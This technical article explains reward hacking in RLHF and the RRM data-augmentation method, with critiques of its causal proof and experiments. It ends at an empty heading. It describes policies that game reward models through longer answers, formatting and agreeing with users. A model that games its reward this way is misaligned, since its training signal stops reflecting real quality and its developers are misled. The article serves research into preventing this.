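# Robust Reward Model Training (RRM): Causal Data Augmentation Against Reward Hacking

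## Reward models and how they are hacked

Robust reward model training (RRM) is a method for training reward models, which judge a language model's responses during its training. The method adds training examples in which one or both responses answer a different prompt, so that a reward model gains little by favoring length, formatting or stock phrases. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *RRM*, which went online that September and appeared the next year at ICLR, a machine learning conference. Sixteen of the 18 authors worked at Google DeepMind, and the other two were interns there.

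Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way to make language models more helpful and less harmful. People compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. A reward model learns to predict their choices, because asking people about every new response would cost too much. RLHF then trains the language model, called the policy, to produce responses that the reward model scores higher. Reward hacking occurs when the policy's scores rise because of flaws in the reward model instead of better responses.

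### How preference pairs become a reward

A training example consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. Most reward models follow the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives each response a score $r(x,y)$ and turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

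Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Equal scores mean a 50% chance for each response; a lead of one point means 73%, and a lead of two points 88%. Training minimizes the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(r)=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

which shrinks as the preferred response pulls ahead of the rejected one. Only the gap matters. As Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out, adding any constant that depends on the prompt alone leaves the loss unchanged. A reward model therefore learns from whatever separates winners from losers, and nothing in the loss tells a better answer from a longer one. If 80% of the winning responses are longer, Liu and colleagues observe, a reward model can reach 80% accuracy by counting tokens (the word fragments that language models process).

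RRM uses a pairwise ranking model. A language model reads the prompt and both responses, labeled A and B, and outputs the letter of the better one. The probability it assigns to "A" estimates $P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)$. Randomly swapping the two responses during training keeps the model from favoring one position. The pairwise model includes Bradley–Terry as a special case and is more flexible because it doesn't have to reduce each response to a single score before comparing them, but it can still learn to pick the longer response.

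### From reward to policy

In the classical setup, reinforcement learning adjusts the policy $\pi$ to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from a reference model, usually the policy's own starting point. A large $\beta$ keeps the policy close to the reference model, while a small one lets it move further to increase reward. The usual training algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO).

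Best-of-N needs no further training. The policy generates N responses, the reward model ranks them, and the user sees the top one. This also moves the output away from the original distribution, by a KL divergence of at most $\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}$, or about 3.2 for N = 64.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on preferred and rejected responses, without a reinforcement learning loop. It keeps the Bradley–Terry loss but replaces $r(x,y)$ with $\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$, so a response's reward depends on how much more likely it is under the policy than under the reference model. The preference pairs may come from people or from a reward model that ranks sampled responses. In the second case, the reward model's flaws reach the policy through its training data.

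### Overoptimization

By 2022 researchers had often seen policies get worse while their measured reward kept rising, but human judgments were too expensive to measure the effect carefully. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), all at OpenAI, replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores they treated as true quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then optimized policies against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

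It rose, peaked and fell. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, they fitted one curve for each method:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The coefficients differ between the two methods (and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL penalty above). Broadly, $\alpha$ sets how fast true quality rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly overoptimization reduces it. The best-of-N curve is a parabola that peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$. Reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-N, both before and after its peak at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then held at N = 60,000.

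Larger proxies and more training comparisons reduced the decline in gold reward, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Gold reward peaked at almost the same KL distance for a policy with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion. The KL penalty, intended as a safeguard, had an effect similar to stopping training early. It did not increase the gold reward at a given distance, though the researchers thought this result might depend on their training settings. A gold model also cannot reveal the mistakes of human raters, who sometimes choose a response that only looks right.

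These were GPT-3 models, but the hump-shaped curve has since appeared in DPO, which does not use a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters on a summarization dataset with DPO and two related methods. Under loose KL constraints, the win rate peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data and then declined. The 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well when win rates judged by GPT-4 replaced the gold score.

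### Length and other shortcuts

The most common symptom of reward hacking is verbosity. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of RLHF's apparent gain comes from longer output. They used 7-billion-parameter Llama models and three preference datasets: WebGPT (questions with long answers, labeled by humans), Stack (technical questions, with labels from upvotes) and RLCD (synthetic dialogues). To separate the effect of length from other factors, they sorted responses into bins 20 tokens wide and measured how much reward rose within each bin. They also ran PPO with a reward based only on length.

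| Result from Singhal and colleagues | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs won by the longer response | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of learned reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Mean response length before and after PPO (tokens) | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Win rate over the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
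| Win rate over the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

On WebGPT, raters only slightly preferred longer answers, yet the reward model trained on their choices tracked length closely, and almost all the reward that PPO gained came from writing more. The win rates are harder to interpret because they come from simulated annotators, which may have their own length bias. That bias cannot fully explain the win rates, because picking the longest of eight samples from the starting model won only 48% of comparisons on WebGPT, even though those answers were longer than the length-only policy's. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty pushed the length-only policy toward more descriptive text instead of repetition.

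In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, four at or near the top of a current leaderboard and one older model, DeBERTa. For school mathematics problems, they wrote a short correct answer, a wrong answer of similar length and a correct answer stretched to 477 words on average. DeBERTa favored the long answer, as earlier work would suggest. Several of the newer models, whose developers had curated the data against verbosity, had the opposite bias and more often ranked a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

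Other biases also remained in all five models:

- Opening a correct answer with an admission of uncertainty cut accuracy by an average of 22.6%.
- The position of the right option in a multiple-choice list shifted results by 2 to 28%.
- If the user suggested a wrong answer to a question that the reward model otherwise got right, it sided with the user in 24 to 63% of cases.
- Rewards correlated with how closely a text resembled the style of particular language models, weakly on average (about 0.1) but at 0.2 to 0.4 for some.

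Fein and colleagues reduced the biases related to length, uncertainty and position by deleting a single direction from the reward model's internal activations. This method was not effective against agreement with the user or sensitivity to model style. The distinction matters for RRM, which targets artifacts, meaning response features that do not depend on the prompt. Length is an artifact, but agreement with the user is not, because recognizing it requires knowing what the user said in the prompt.

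### Remedies and their limits

One precaution is to train several reward models and not rely on any single one. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models that differed only in their random seeds. They scored each response by the lowest of the five rewards, or by the average minus a penalty for disagreement. In a gold-model setup like the one from 2022, but with a quarter of the labels flipped to imitate human noise, both rules stopped overoptimization in best-of-N up to N = 12,500 and raised the final gold score by as much as 75%. PPO still overoptimized unless they added a small KL penalty, which did little harm to performance. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which hurt performance.

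Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less optimistic conclusion with human preference data. They pretrained five models from scratch and fine-tuned each five times. Ensembles whose members differed in pretraining did better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and both beat single models. Yet all the members could make the same mistake. Models trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, and assistants overused formulaic answer formats. Taking the minimum of five rewards does not correct an error that all five share. This probably explains much of the gap between the two studies, since random label noise differs from a habit that human raters share, which every model trained on their choices can learn.

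*ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) targets length specifically. Its reward model has two output heads on a shared network, one for quality and one for length, and the sum of their outputs must predict the human choice. One extra loss term pushes the quality head's correlation with token count toward zero and raises the length head's correlation with it. Another keeps the two heads' weight vectors orthogonal. *ODIN* discards the length head before reinforcement learning. The quality head's correlation with length was −0.03, and its accuracy on held-out preferences was 69.2%, against 70.1% for an ordinary reward model.

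On pairs where people had chosen the shorter response, accuracy rose from 39.3% to 45.4% but remained below chance. The method also needs a quantity to correlate with. Token counts are easy to compute, but Chen and colleagues left other kinds of hacking to future work.

DPO has no separate reward model to repair, so Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, subtracted a penalty $\alpha|y|$ from the reward before deriving the loss, where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. This adds the margin $\alpha|y_w|-\alpha|y_l|$ inside the logistic function of the DPO loss, so pairs with a shorter winner influence the policy more than pairs with a longer one. Preferred answers in the dialogue data averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7, yet ordinary DPO produced answers about twice as long as the data. At matched length, the penalty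 improved win rates by close to 20% on dialogue and 15% on summaries.

Penalizing length did not stop overoptimization. When Rafailov and colleagues added a length penalty to a 2.8-billion-parameter model, quality still peaked and then fell, so the policy could evidently exploit more than length. They thought the penalty might even make the problem worse.

*On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) later traced overoptimization mainly to the reward model's hidden states, the vectors from which the final layer computes the score. The magnitudes (norms) of these vectors spread too widely, and a very large vector can produce an extreme reward on unfamiliar input. The proposed remedy is to push the rewards in each training batch to sum to zero, which limits the outliers. A policy trained with the resulting reward model wrote responses 40%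 shorter and gained 7% in win rate on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark. The method needs no list of artifacts, but it works by limiting how large a reward can grow, so a modest bonus for bold type could remain.

Singhal and colleagues had already tried a countermeasure closer to RRM. They relabeled a rejected response as the winner and paired it with a randomly drawn response to another prompt. On WebGPT, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.72 to 0.35 and accuracy rose from 61.5% to 62.5%, although the procedure does not explicitly target length. Much of the bias remained, and on RLCD the resulting policy wrote even longer answers than the ordinary policy.

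A length correction only addresses a bias that someone has already identified, and general-purpose remedies slow reward hacking without removing the biases that all reward models learn from the data. Markdown, emojis and stock openings can all earn undeserved reward, and Liu and colleagues argue that nobody can observe every such artifact, let alone adjust for each. RRM is their attempt to remove these artifacts as a class, without having to identify each one.

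## The causal argument and the augmented data

To remove artifacts that nobody has listed, RRM needs a definition that covers them all. Liu and colleagues supply one with a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one quantity to another means that the first influences the second. The graph contains these quantities:

- $X$ is the prompt, and $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ are the two responses.
- $S$, the contextual signal, measures how much better one response serves this prompt than the other does. It depends on the prompt and both responses.
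- $A$, the artifact, depends on the responses alone.
- $C$ is the preference label, which is 1 if $Y_1$ wins and 0 if $Y_2$ wins.

Arrows run from the prompt and responses to $S$, from the responses to $A$, and from $S$ to $C$. There may also be an arrow from $A$ to $C$, which is absent under hypothesis $H_0$ and present under $H_1$. A good reward model should judge as if $H_0$ were true. A further assumption is that $S$ and $A$ together capture everything that matters for the label, so that $P(C\mid X,Y_1,Y_2)=P(C\mid S,A)$.

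### Why ordinary preference data cannot settle it

Proposition 3.1 in the paper states that ordinary reward model training cannot always distinguish $H_0$ from $H_1$. The proof is an example. Suppose that $Y_1$ wins with probability $\sigma(\beta_s S+\beta_a A+\alpha)$, leaving aside a noise term, and that the artifact tracks the contextual signal perfectly, so that $A=kS+m$ with $k>0$. Then

$$\beta_s S+\alpha=(\beta_s-k)\,S+A+(\alpha-m).$$

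The left side ignores the artifact and the right side gives it a weight of 1, yet both make the same prediction for every training pair.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the danger with questions about computing abbreviations. In the training data, each correct answer is in bold ("**Random Access Memory**") and each wrong one is plain ("Royal Air Maroc"). A model that judges answers by the prompt and a model that judges them by their asterisks both get every training example right. They prefer different answers only when a new question, about the abbreviation TPU, has a plain correct answer, "Tensor Processing Unit", and a bold wrong one, "**Thermoplastic polyurethane**".

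Real artifacts rarely track quality this closely. In RRM's original data, the longer response loses about 40% of the comparisons, which gives a model some evidence against simply counting tokens. Proposition 3.1 therefore proves that the confusion is possible, but not how common it is. The example also leaves out the case where human raters really do favor longer answers. In that case $H_1$ is true of their labels, a reward model that learns to favor length is predicting those labels correctly, and RRM has to override part of the raters' judgment.

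Liu and colleagues trace the problem to the way people collect preference data. Both responses in a pair always address the prompt, so a model can often compare them without using the prompt. Pairing the same responses with an unrelated prompt $x'$ would expose this, because neither response helps with $x'$. If the model's estimate of $P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x')$ is far from 50%, it must be relying on artifacts.

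*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) sets out assumptions under which associations in preference data have a causal meaning. One is positivity, which requires every relevant combination of prompt and responses to have some chance of appearing. Ordinary preference data violate it for off-topic responses, and RRM fills this gap by adding comparisons that include them, labeled by rule. Another assumption is unconfoundedness, which fails if, for example, a user's expertise affects both the texts they see and the choices they make. Shuffling responses does not remove this confounding, because the original comparisons stay in the training set.

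### Two independence relations

The rules for the new labels come from d-separation, a test for reading off a causal graph which quantities should be statistically independent. Shoe size and reading skill rise together among schoolchildren because both depend on age. Among children of the same age, the link disappears. In the language of graphs, fixing age blocks the path between the two. (Fixing a common effect does the opposite and can link two causes that were unrelated.)

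If there is no arrow from $A$ to $C$, the artifact and the label are connected only through the responses, which shape both $A$ and $S$. Two relations follow:

- **R1:** $A\perp C\mid (Y_1,Y_2)$. Once the responses are fixed, the artifact carries no further information about the label.
- **R2:** $A\perp C\mid S$. Once the contextual signal is fixed, the artifact carries no further information about the label.

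Liu and colleagues use each relation to construct data. Following R1, they keep the two responses and change the prompt, which changes the label. Following R2, they keep a prompt with its own response as the winner and vary the losing response, which changes the artifacts but not the label.

### Building the new pairs

The procedure needs no new text and no human labels. The code shuffles a copy of the dataset, shuffles it again to make a second copy, and reads the original and both copies in parallel. Each prompt thus arrives with its own two responses and four from other prompts. Suppose that the shuffles bring together these three invented examples:

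| | Prompt | Winner (W) | Loser (L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What is the capital of Australia? | **Canberra is the capital.** | Sydney is the capital. |
| 2 | How long should I boil an egg for a firm yolk? | **Boil it for ten minutes.** | Boil it for two minutes. |
| 3 | Who wrote *Middlemarch*? | **George Eliot wrote *Middlemarch*.** | Jane Austen wrote *Middlemarch*. |

Six responses make 15 pairs. A response counts as contextual if it comes from the same example as the prompt. When both responses are contextual, the human label stands. When only one is, it wins, and when neither is, the pair is a tie, with a target probability of 50%. For prompt 1, this gives:

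| Kind | Pairs shown with prompt 1 | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Original (1) | W1 against L1 | W1 wins |
| Non-contextual (4) | W1 against W2, L2, W3 and L3 | W1 wins |
| Non-contextual (4) | L1 against W2, L2, W3 and L3 | L1 wins |
| Neutral (6) | W2–L2, W3–L3, W2–W3, W2–L3, L2–W3, L2–L3 | Tie |

Each original example therefore produces 14 new ones. Combining all three prompts with the same six responses would give 45 examples, but Liu and colleagues keep only those with the first prompt. The code uses the other two prompts when it reaches their examples in the dataset.

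The pair W2–L2 applies R1. "Boil it for ten minutes" wins when the question is about eggs and ties when it is about Australia, so the two responses alone can't predict both labels. The pairs in which L1 wins look odd because they reward the claim that Sydney is the capital. Liu and colleagues assume that a rejected response is still acceptable, because it usually comes from a language model that was answering the prompt. Singhal and colleagues had tried similar pairs. RRM adds the ties and the pairs in which W1 wins.

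### Why artifacts balance

A shuffle only reorders the examples, so each copy contains every response exactly once. Every response in the dataset therefore appears four times as a winner and four times as a loser in the non-contextual pairs. Winners and losers in these pairs have exactly the same average length, share of bold type and number of emojis. The same holds for any other feature of a single response, including features nobody has thought of. This argument is the strongest part of the method's rationale and requires no causal theory.

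In the invented example, bold type perfectly predicts the human label before augmentation. Four of the eight non-contextual pairs compare a bold response with a plain one, and each style wins two. Four neutral pairs also compare the two styles and end in ties. If a tie counts as half a win, bold responses score 5 out of 9 after augmentation, compared with 1 out of 1 before.

For length, suppose that the winner is longer in 60% of the original pairs. In a non-contextual pair, winner and loser come from the same pool, so the winner is longer about half the time. With one original pair for every eight non-contextual ones, the overall share is

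$$\frac{0.6+8\times 0.5}{9}\approx 0.51.$$

Across this mixture, a model that always picks the longer response does barely better than chance.

### The filter

The 700,000 original pairs yield 9.8 million new ones, and training on all of them would take a lot of compute. Liu and colleagues therefore score a random half of the new pairs with the ordinary RM and keep only those whose predicted probability is at least 0.2 away from the target. This means they keep non-contextual pairs if the RM gives the labeled winner a probability of 80% or less, and neutral pairs if it gives either response 70% or more. With the original pairs included, the final training set has 2.4 million examples.

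About 1.7 million new pairs therefore passed, or 35% of those scored. Many are probably neutral, because an ordinary RM can usually distinguish a relevant answer to a question about Australia from an answer about eggs, but it wasn't trained to score two irrelevant answers equally. If it had handled every non-contextual pair well and every neutral pair badly, 43% would have passed.

The filter also raises the share of original pairs from 7% of the unfiltered mixture to 29% of the final data. It selects the RM's mistakes rather than a random sample, which would give the longer response about 53% of the wins, with ties again counted as half. An RM that favors length errs most often when the off-topic response is longer, so the surviving non-contextual pairs should lean toward shorter winners. This fits the final dataset, in which winners are slightly shorter than losers on average.

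### The gap in Proposition 3.2

Proposition 3.2 makes a much stronger claim than balance. It states that if a reward model is trained on the original data and the 14 kinds of new pair, there is no causal edge from $A$ to $C$. According to the two-sentence proof, if the edge existed, R1 and R2 would fail, which would contradict how the non-contextual and neutral pairs were built.

The argument overlooks the original pairs, which are still in the training set with their human labels. A counterexample (not one that Liu and colleagues discuss) is a judge that follows three rules:

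1. If only one response fits the prompt, choose it.
2. If neither fits, give each a probability of 50%.
3. If both fit, give the longer one a probability of 60%.

This judge predicts every augmented label correctly, and its length bias on the original pairs matches the bias in the data. Length affects its preference only when both responses are on topic, and then it has its full effect. Best-of-N and DPO almost always compare responses to the same prompt, so the bias remains in the comparisons where a policy can exploit it.

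More data of the same kind would not close this loophole. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, the best prediction for each kind of pair depends only on the labels those pairs receive. Apart from rare accidents of shuffling, no augmented example contains two responses written for its prompt. The ideal prediction for two on-topic responses is therefore the same with or without RRM. The overall figure of 51% combines about 50% in the non-contextual pairs with 60% in the originals.

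RRM can still help, because real reward models are not ideal learners. Suppose that a model's score has the form

$$r(x,y)=q(x,y)+b\,\ell(y),$$

where $q$ measures how well the response serves the prompt, $\ell$ is its length and $b$ is a single weight for length. Two off-topic responses of different lengths can tie only if $b=0$, and the bias then disappears for on-topic responses too. A model that multiplies the length term by a check for relevance escapes this pressure. Large language models can represent either rule. Which one they learn depends on how training generalizes from off-topic pairs to on-topic ones, and only experiments can answer that.

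The two independence relations are also too weak for the proof. A response's text determines its length, so length cannot vary once the two responses are fixed, and R1 holds for length whether or not length affects the label. The paper assumes faithfulness, meaning that every independence in the data reflects the structure of the graph, but this assumption fails for such features. R2 is false in the original pairs if $S$ records only whether a response is on topic, because length still predicts the winner there. If $S$ also includes finer differences in quality, R2 might hold in those pairs, but that would depend on the human raters, not on the augmentation.

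Even if the independence truly held in the data, that would not prove that the model is counterfactually invariant to an artifact, meaning that its output stays the same when only the artifact changes. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) shows that conditional independence is necessary but not sufficient for counterfactual invariance, although enforcing the independence worked well in that paper's experiments. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes, 2023) proves that conditional independence puts no limit on how far a model can be from invariant.

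*Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) has an example that resembles RRM's loophole. In the example, restaurant reviews combine "is" or "isn't" with "delicious" or "disappointing", and all four combinations are equally common. Neither word alone predicts whether a review is positive, yet replacing "is" with "isn't" always reverses the sentiment. Similarly, length can be nearly uninformative across RRM's whole training set and still decide a comparison between two on-topic answers.

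A valid proof would need an extra premise about the model, for example that an artifact affects its judgment in the same way whether or not the responses fit the prompt. Alternatively, the data could include on-topic ties, such as the same correct answer in bold and in plain type. Liu and colleagues mention constructing pairs with matched artifacts as future work.

Later papers describe this kind of augmentation more cautiously. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) says that RRM "attenuates" the effect of artifacts. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) uses a variant of the neutral pairs and says that this variant trains a reward model to disregard spurious differences "when causal relevance is absent", which is what the three-rule judge does.

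The same gap weakens Liu and colleagues' claims about earlier remedies. They present RRM as a more general form of *ODIN*, which separates length from quality, because RRM also covers artifacts that nobody has observed. They also call RRM equivalent to the length adjustment in AlpacaEval-2 and argue that it makes the length penalty in DPO unnecessary. The goals overlap, and RRM's is broader. But *ODIN* acts on the original pairs, whose labels RRM leaves unchanged, so it can reduce a bias that RRM might miss. For length, the two methods could complement each other.

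### Prompt-independent qualities worth keeping

In the graph, an artifact is any feature of a response that does not depend on the prompt, even if the feature is desirable. Good grammar and courtesy are therefore artifacts, and so is factual accuracy. In the invented example, "George Eliot wrote *Middlemarch*" is true and "Jane Austen wrote *Middlemarch*" is false whatever the prompt, but RRM labels them a tie when the question is about Australia.

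Liu and colleagues acknowledge the problem in an appendix, using safety as their main example. In half of the non-contextual pairs, a rejected response becomes the winner, and that response may be unsafe. A neutral pair can also assign equal probabilities to a safe response and an unsafe one. Liu and colleagues warn that either could lead to unwanted behavior.

This might happen with refusals. Suppose a user asks how to pick a neighbor's lock, and the rejected response gives instructions. RRM may pair it with "I can't help with that" from another example. The refusal would suit this prompt too, but under the labeling rule it is off topic and the instructions are labeled as preferred. Lu and colleagues ran into a related problem, because safe refusals could look less relevant than dangerous answers on their measure of how well a response matches the prompt's intent. They therefore don't apply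 the measure to pairs in which the preferred response scores much worse on it than the rejected one.

RRM's filter probably makes the problem worse, a risk that the appendix does not mention. An ordinary RM with sound safety training would prefer the refusal to the lock-picking instructions. Its prediction would be far from the assigned label, so the filter would keep the pair even though the RM was right. The filter would be more likely to remove pairs on which the RM already favored the unsafe response.

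Liu and colleagues propose two remedies for future work. One is to score the winners with a separate safety model and discard examples in which the winner scores poorly. This would catch the lock-picking instructions, but a neutral pair has no winner to check, so ties between safe and unsafe responses would need a separate rule. The other is to use AI feedback, as in Constitutional AI, where a language model judges responses against written principles. The feedback would check that winners are of high quality and that labels follow rules on safety, style and factuality. This could repair both kinds of pair, and developers would still not need to list the artifacts they want to remove. However, RRM would lose some of its simplicity because they would have to specify which prompt-independent qualities to keep.

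## The authors' experiments

Liu and colleagues measured how often the RM and the RRM each picked the better of two responses, and how good a policy became when guided by each. Both reward models started as Gemma-2-9b-it, a 9-billion-parameter chat model from Google.

The 700,000 original pairs come from a public mixture of eight datasets assembled by RLHFlow, an open-source project. UltraFeedback, the largest, supplies over 40% of them, and its ratings come from GPT-4 rather than people. About 20% of the pairs involve mathematics, code or logic, and 3% involve safety.

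Liu and colleagues trained each reward model for one pass over its data. Because the augmented set is larger, the RRM received more than three times as many training steps as the baseline. Repeating the original pairs would probably not have improved the baseline, because they found that a single pass worked best. But they didn't train a control model on an equal amount of other additional data.

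### Accuracy on RewardBench

RewardBench contains about 3,000 prompts, each with a good and a bad response, and measures how often a reward model picks the good one. Random guessing would score 50%. The Chat category covers ordinary conversation. In Chat Hard, the bad response often looks more polished than the good one. Safety mixes requests that a model should refuse with harmless ones that only sound dangerous, and Reasoning covers mathematics and code. Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with a smaller model of about 2 billion parameters, Gemma-2-2b-it.

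| Accuracy (%) | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM, 9B | 97.77 | 51.54 | 78.54 | 94.58 | 80.61 |
| RRM, 9B | 96.51 | 65.57 | 83.90 | 90.62 | 84.15 |
| RM, 2B | 96.49 | 42.54 | 72.70 | 72.30 | 71.01 |
| RRM, 2B | 97.21 | 49.01 | 72.71 | 70.08 | 72.25 |

For the 9B models, Chat Hard accounts for nearly all of the 3.54-point gain in the average, because the improvement in Safety roughly cancels the losses in Chat and Reasoning. The RM's accuracy on Chat Hard was close to chance, and the RRM ranked 64 more of the 456 pairs correctly. In about half of Chat Hard's pairs, the bad response answers a different but related instruction. RRM's non-contextual pairs train a similar skill on easier examples, in which the losing response usually has nothing to do with the prompt. The gain is therefore good evidence that the RRM makes better use of the prompt,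 but weaker evidence that it relies less on artifacts when both responses do what the user asked.

On Reasoning, the error rate rose from 5.4% to 9.4%. Liu and colleagues suggest that artifacts matter less in mathematics and code, where developers could check answers against known solutions instead. That would explain a lack of improvement, but not a decline. Their comment on the 2B results, that good reasoning may be partly independent of the prompt, is more helpful. RRM's labels don't account for quality that is independent of the prompt, so a wrong calculation can be labeled as equal to a correct one, or even better.

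By the same argument, the RRM should have trouble with safety, but the 9B model improved there by more than 5 points. The results aren't separated into dangerous and harmless requests, so it is unclear whether the RRM got better at favoring refusals or helpful answers.

The 2B model's average gain is small, at 1.24 percentage points (the 1.75% in the table's caption is relative to the RM's average). The accompanying text mentions a regression on Safety, although the scores are practically identical. On Chat Hard, the 2B RRM only improved from below chance to about chance.

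### Policies judged by GPT-4

To train policies, Liu and colleagues sampled five responses from Gemma-2-9b-it for each UltraFeedback prompt. A reward model compared all ten pairs, and they then used DPO to train Gemma-2-9b-it on the best and worst responses. They did this with the RM, the RRM, an RRM trained without neutral pairs, and an *ODIN* reward model they trained on the same data as the RM.

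Two benchmarks measured the results. MT-Bench has 80 two-turn conversations, which GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10. AlpacaEval-2 has 805 prompts, and a GPT-4 model compares the policy's response to each with one from a reference model, which Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, identify as the November 2023 preview of GPT-4. The judge tends to favor longer text, so the benchmark also fits a logistic regression to its verdicts. In simplified notation:

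$$P(\text{policy wins on prompt } x)=\sigma\big(\theta+\phi\,g(\Delta\ell)+\psi\,\gamma_x\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the policy's overall strength relative to the reference model, $\Delta\ell$ is the difference in length, and $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of the prompt. The function $g$ is zero for equal lengths and levels off for large differences. The length-controlled win rate is the average prediction with the length term set to zero.

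| Reward model used for DPO | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Raw win rate (%) | Mean length (characters) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM | 33.46 | 41.07 | 2,416 | 7.27 |
| *ODIN* | 48.29 | 37.13 | 1,559 | 8.39 |
| RRM | 52.49 | 43.31 | 1,723 | 8.31 |
| RRM without neutral pairs | 51.73 | 43.24 | 1,722 | 8.44 |

The RRM's policy leads the RM's by 19 points after length control but by only 2 points before it. GPT-4 rated the two policies' answers about equally before that adjustment, but the RM's policy used 40% more text. The RRM's policy also scores about a point higher on MT-Bench, which has no length control. Much of that difference comes from the second turn, where the RM's policy scored 6.33 and the RRM's 7.87.

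*ODIN* corrects only length, yet it achieves 78% of RRM's length-controlled gain and scores slightly higher than RRM on MT-Bench. The rest of RRM's gain, about 4 points, includes any effect it has on formatting and stock phrases. *AlphaPO* (2025) reports a standard deviation of about 1.4 points for the win rates of similar Gemma policies, so RRM's lead over *ODIN* is probably real. But the lead is modest for a method whose main selling point is that it corrects more than length.

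The neutral pairs contribute even less. Removing them lowers the AlpacaEval-2 score by 0.76 points, well within the noise, and raises the MT-Bench score. Liu and colleagues describe this as a slight loss of quality, but the results show no clear effect either way. This is a problem for the causal argument, which relies on these ties to apply R1. The non-contextual pairs seem to account for most of the improvement.

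Length control also leaves other biases of the GPT-4 judge in place. *AlphaDPO* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested a DPO policy based on Gemma-2-9b-it on Arena-Hard, another benchmark with an AI judge. The policy's win rate was 58.8% without controls, 55.6% with length control and 43.9% with style control. Style control also lowered the untuned model's win rate by about 10 points, so judges evidently reward more than content and length. Liu and colleagues report no style-controlled scores, although formatting is one of the artifacts that RRM should remove. If the RM's policy formats its answers more heavily than RRM's, the judge's bias toward formatting may hide part of RRM's benefit.

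### Against the untuned model

None of these comparisons includes Gemma-2-9b-it, the model that every policy started from. Meng, Xia and Chen's *gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO Model Card* lists its length-controlled win rate as 51.1%, its raw win rate as 38.1% and its mean length as 1,571 characters. Wu and colleagues report length-controlled and raw win rates of 48.7% and 36.5%.

DPO with the ordinary RM therefore seems to have made the model much worse, while DPO with the RRM barely changed it. If the starting win rate was 51.1%, the RM's policy lost almost 18 points and the RRM's gained just over 1. If it was 48.7%, they lost 15 and gained nearly 4, respectively. Either way, at least 80% of the 19-point gap is damage that the RRM avoided. Avoiding it is worthwhile, since the method is meant to prevent reward hacking, but the abstract describes this as "improving" the win rate from 33.46% to 52.49%,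 which sounds like progress over a normal chat model.

The *ODIN* policy hardly differs from the untuned model in win rate or length. The RRM policy's raw win rate is about 5 points higher than the untuned model's, so it may have improved, though its answers are also 10% longer.

The starting model was strong, so further training could make it much worse. *Gemma 2* (2024), Google's report on the model family, lists a Chatbot Arena rating of 1187 for the 9B chat model, based on users' blind comparisons. The original March 2023 version of GPT-4 was rated 1186.

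DPO can take Gemma-2-9b-it well above the RRM's result. Meng and colleagues ran it with preferences from ArmoRM, another public reward model, and list a length-controlled win rate of 67.8%, 15 points higher than that of the policy trained with the RRM. In Wu and colleagues' tests, DPO reached 70.4%. These runs may differ from Liu and colleagues' in training settings as well as in the reward model, so the 15-point gap doesn't show which reward model is better.

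The comparison across research groups is approximate, because sampling settings affect the quality and length of responses. Liu and colleagues could have settled how much of the gap is damage with a direct measurement under their own settings, or with human ratings of at least a few hundred answers. Meng and colleagues did collect user votes for a version of Gemma-2-9b-it trained with SimPO, a relative of DPO, and it did as well as the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 chat model.

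### Length and planted artifacts

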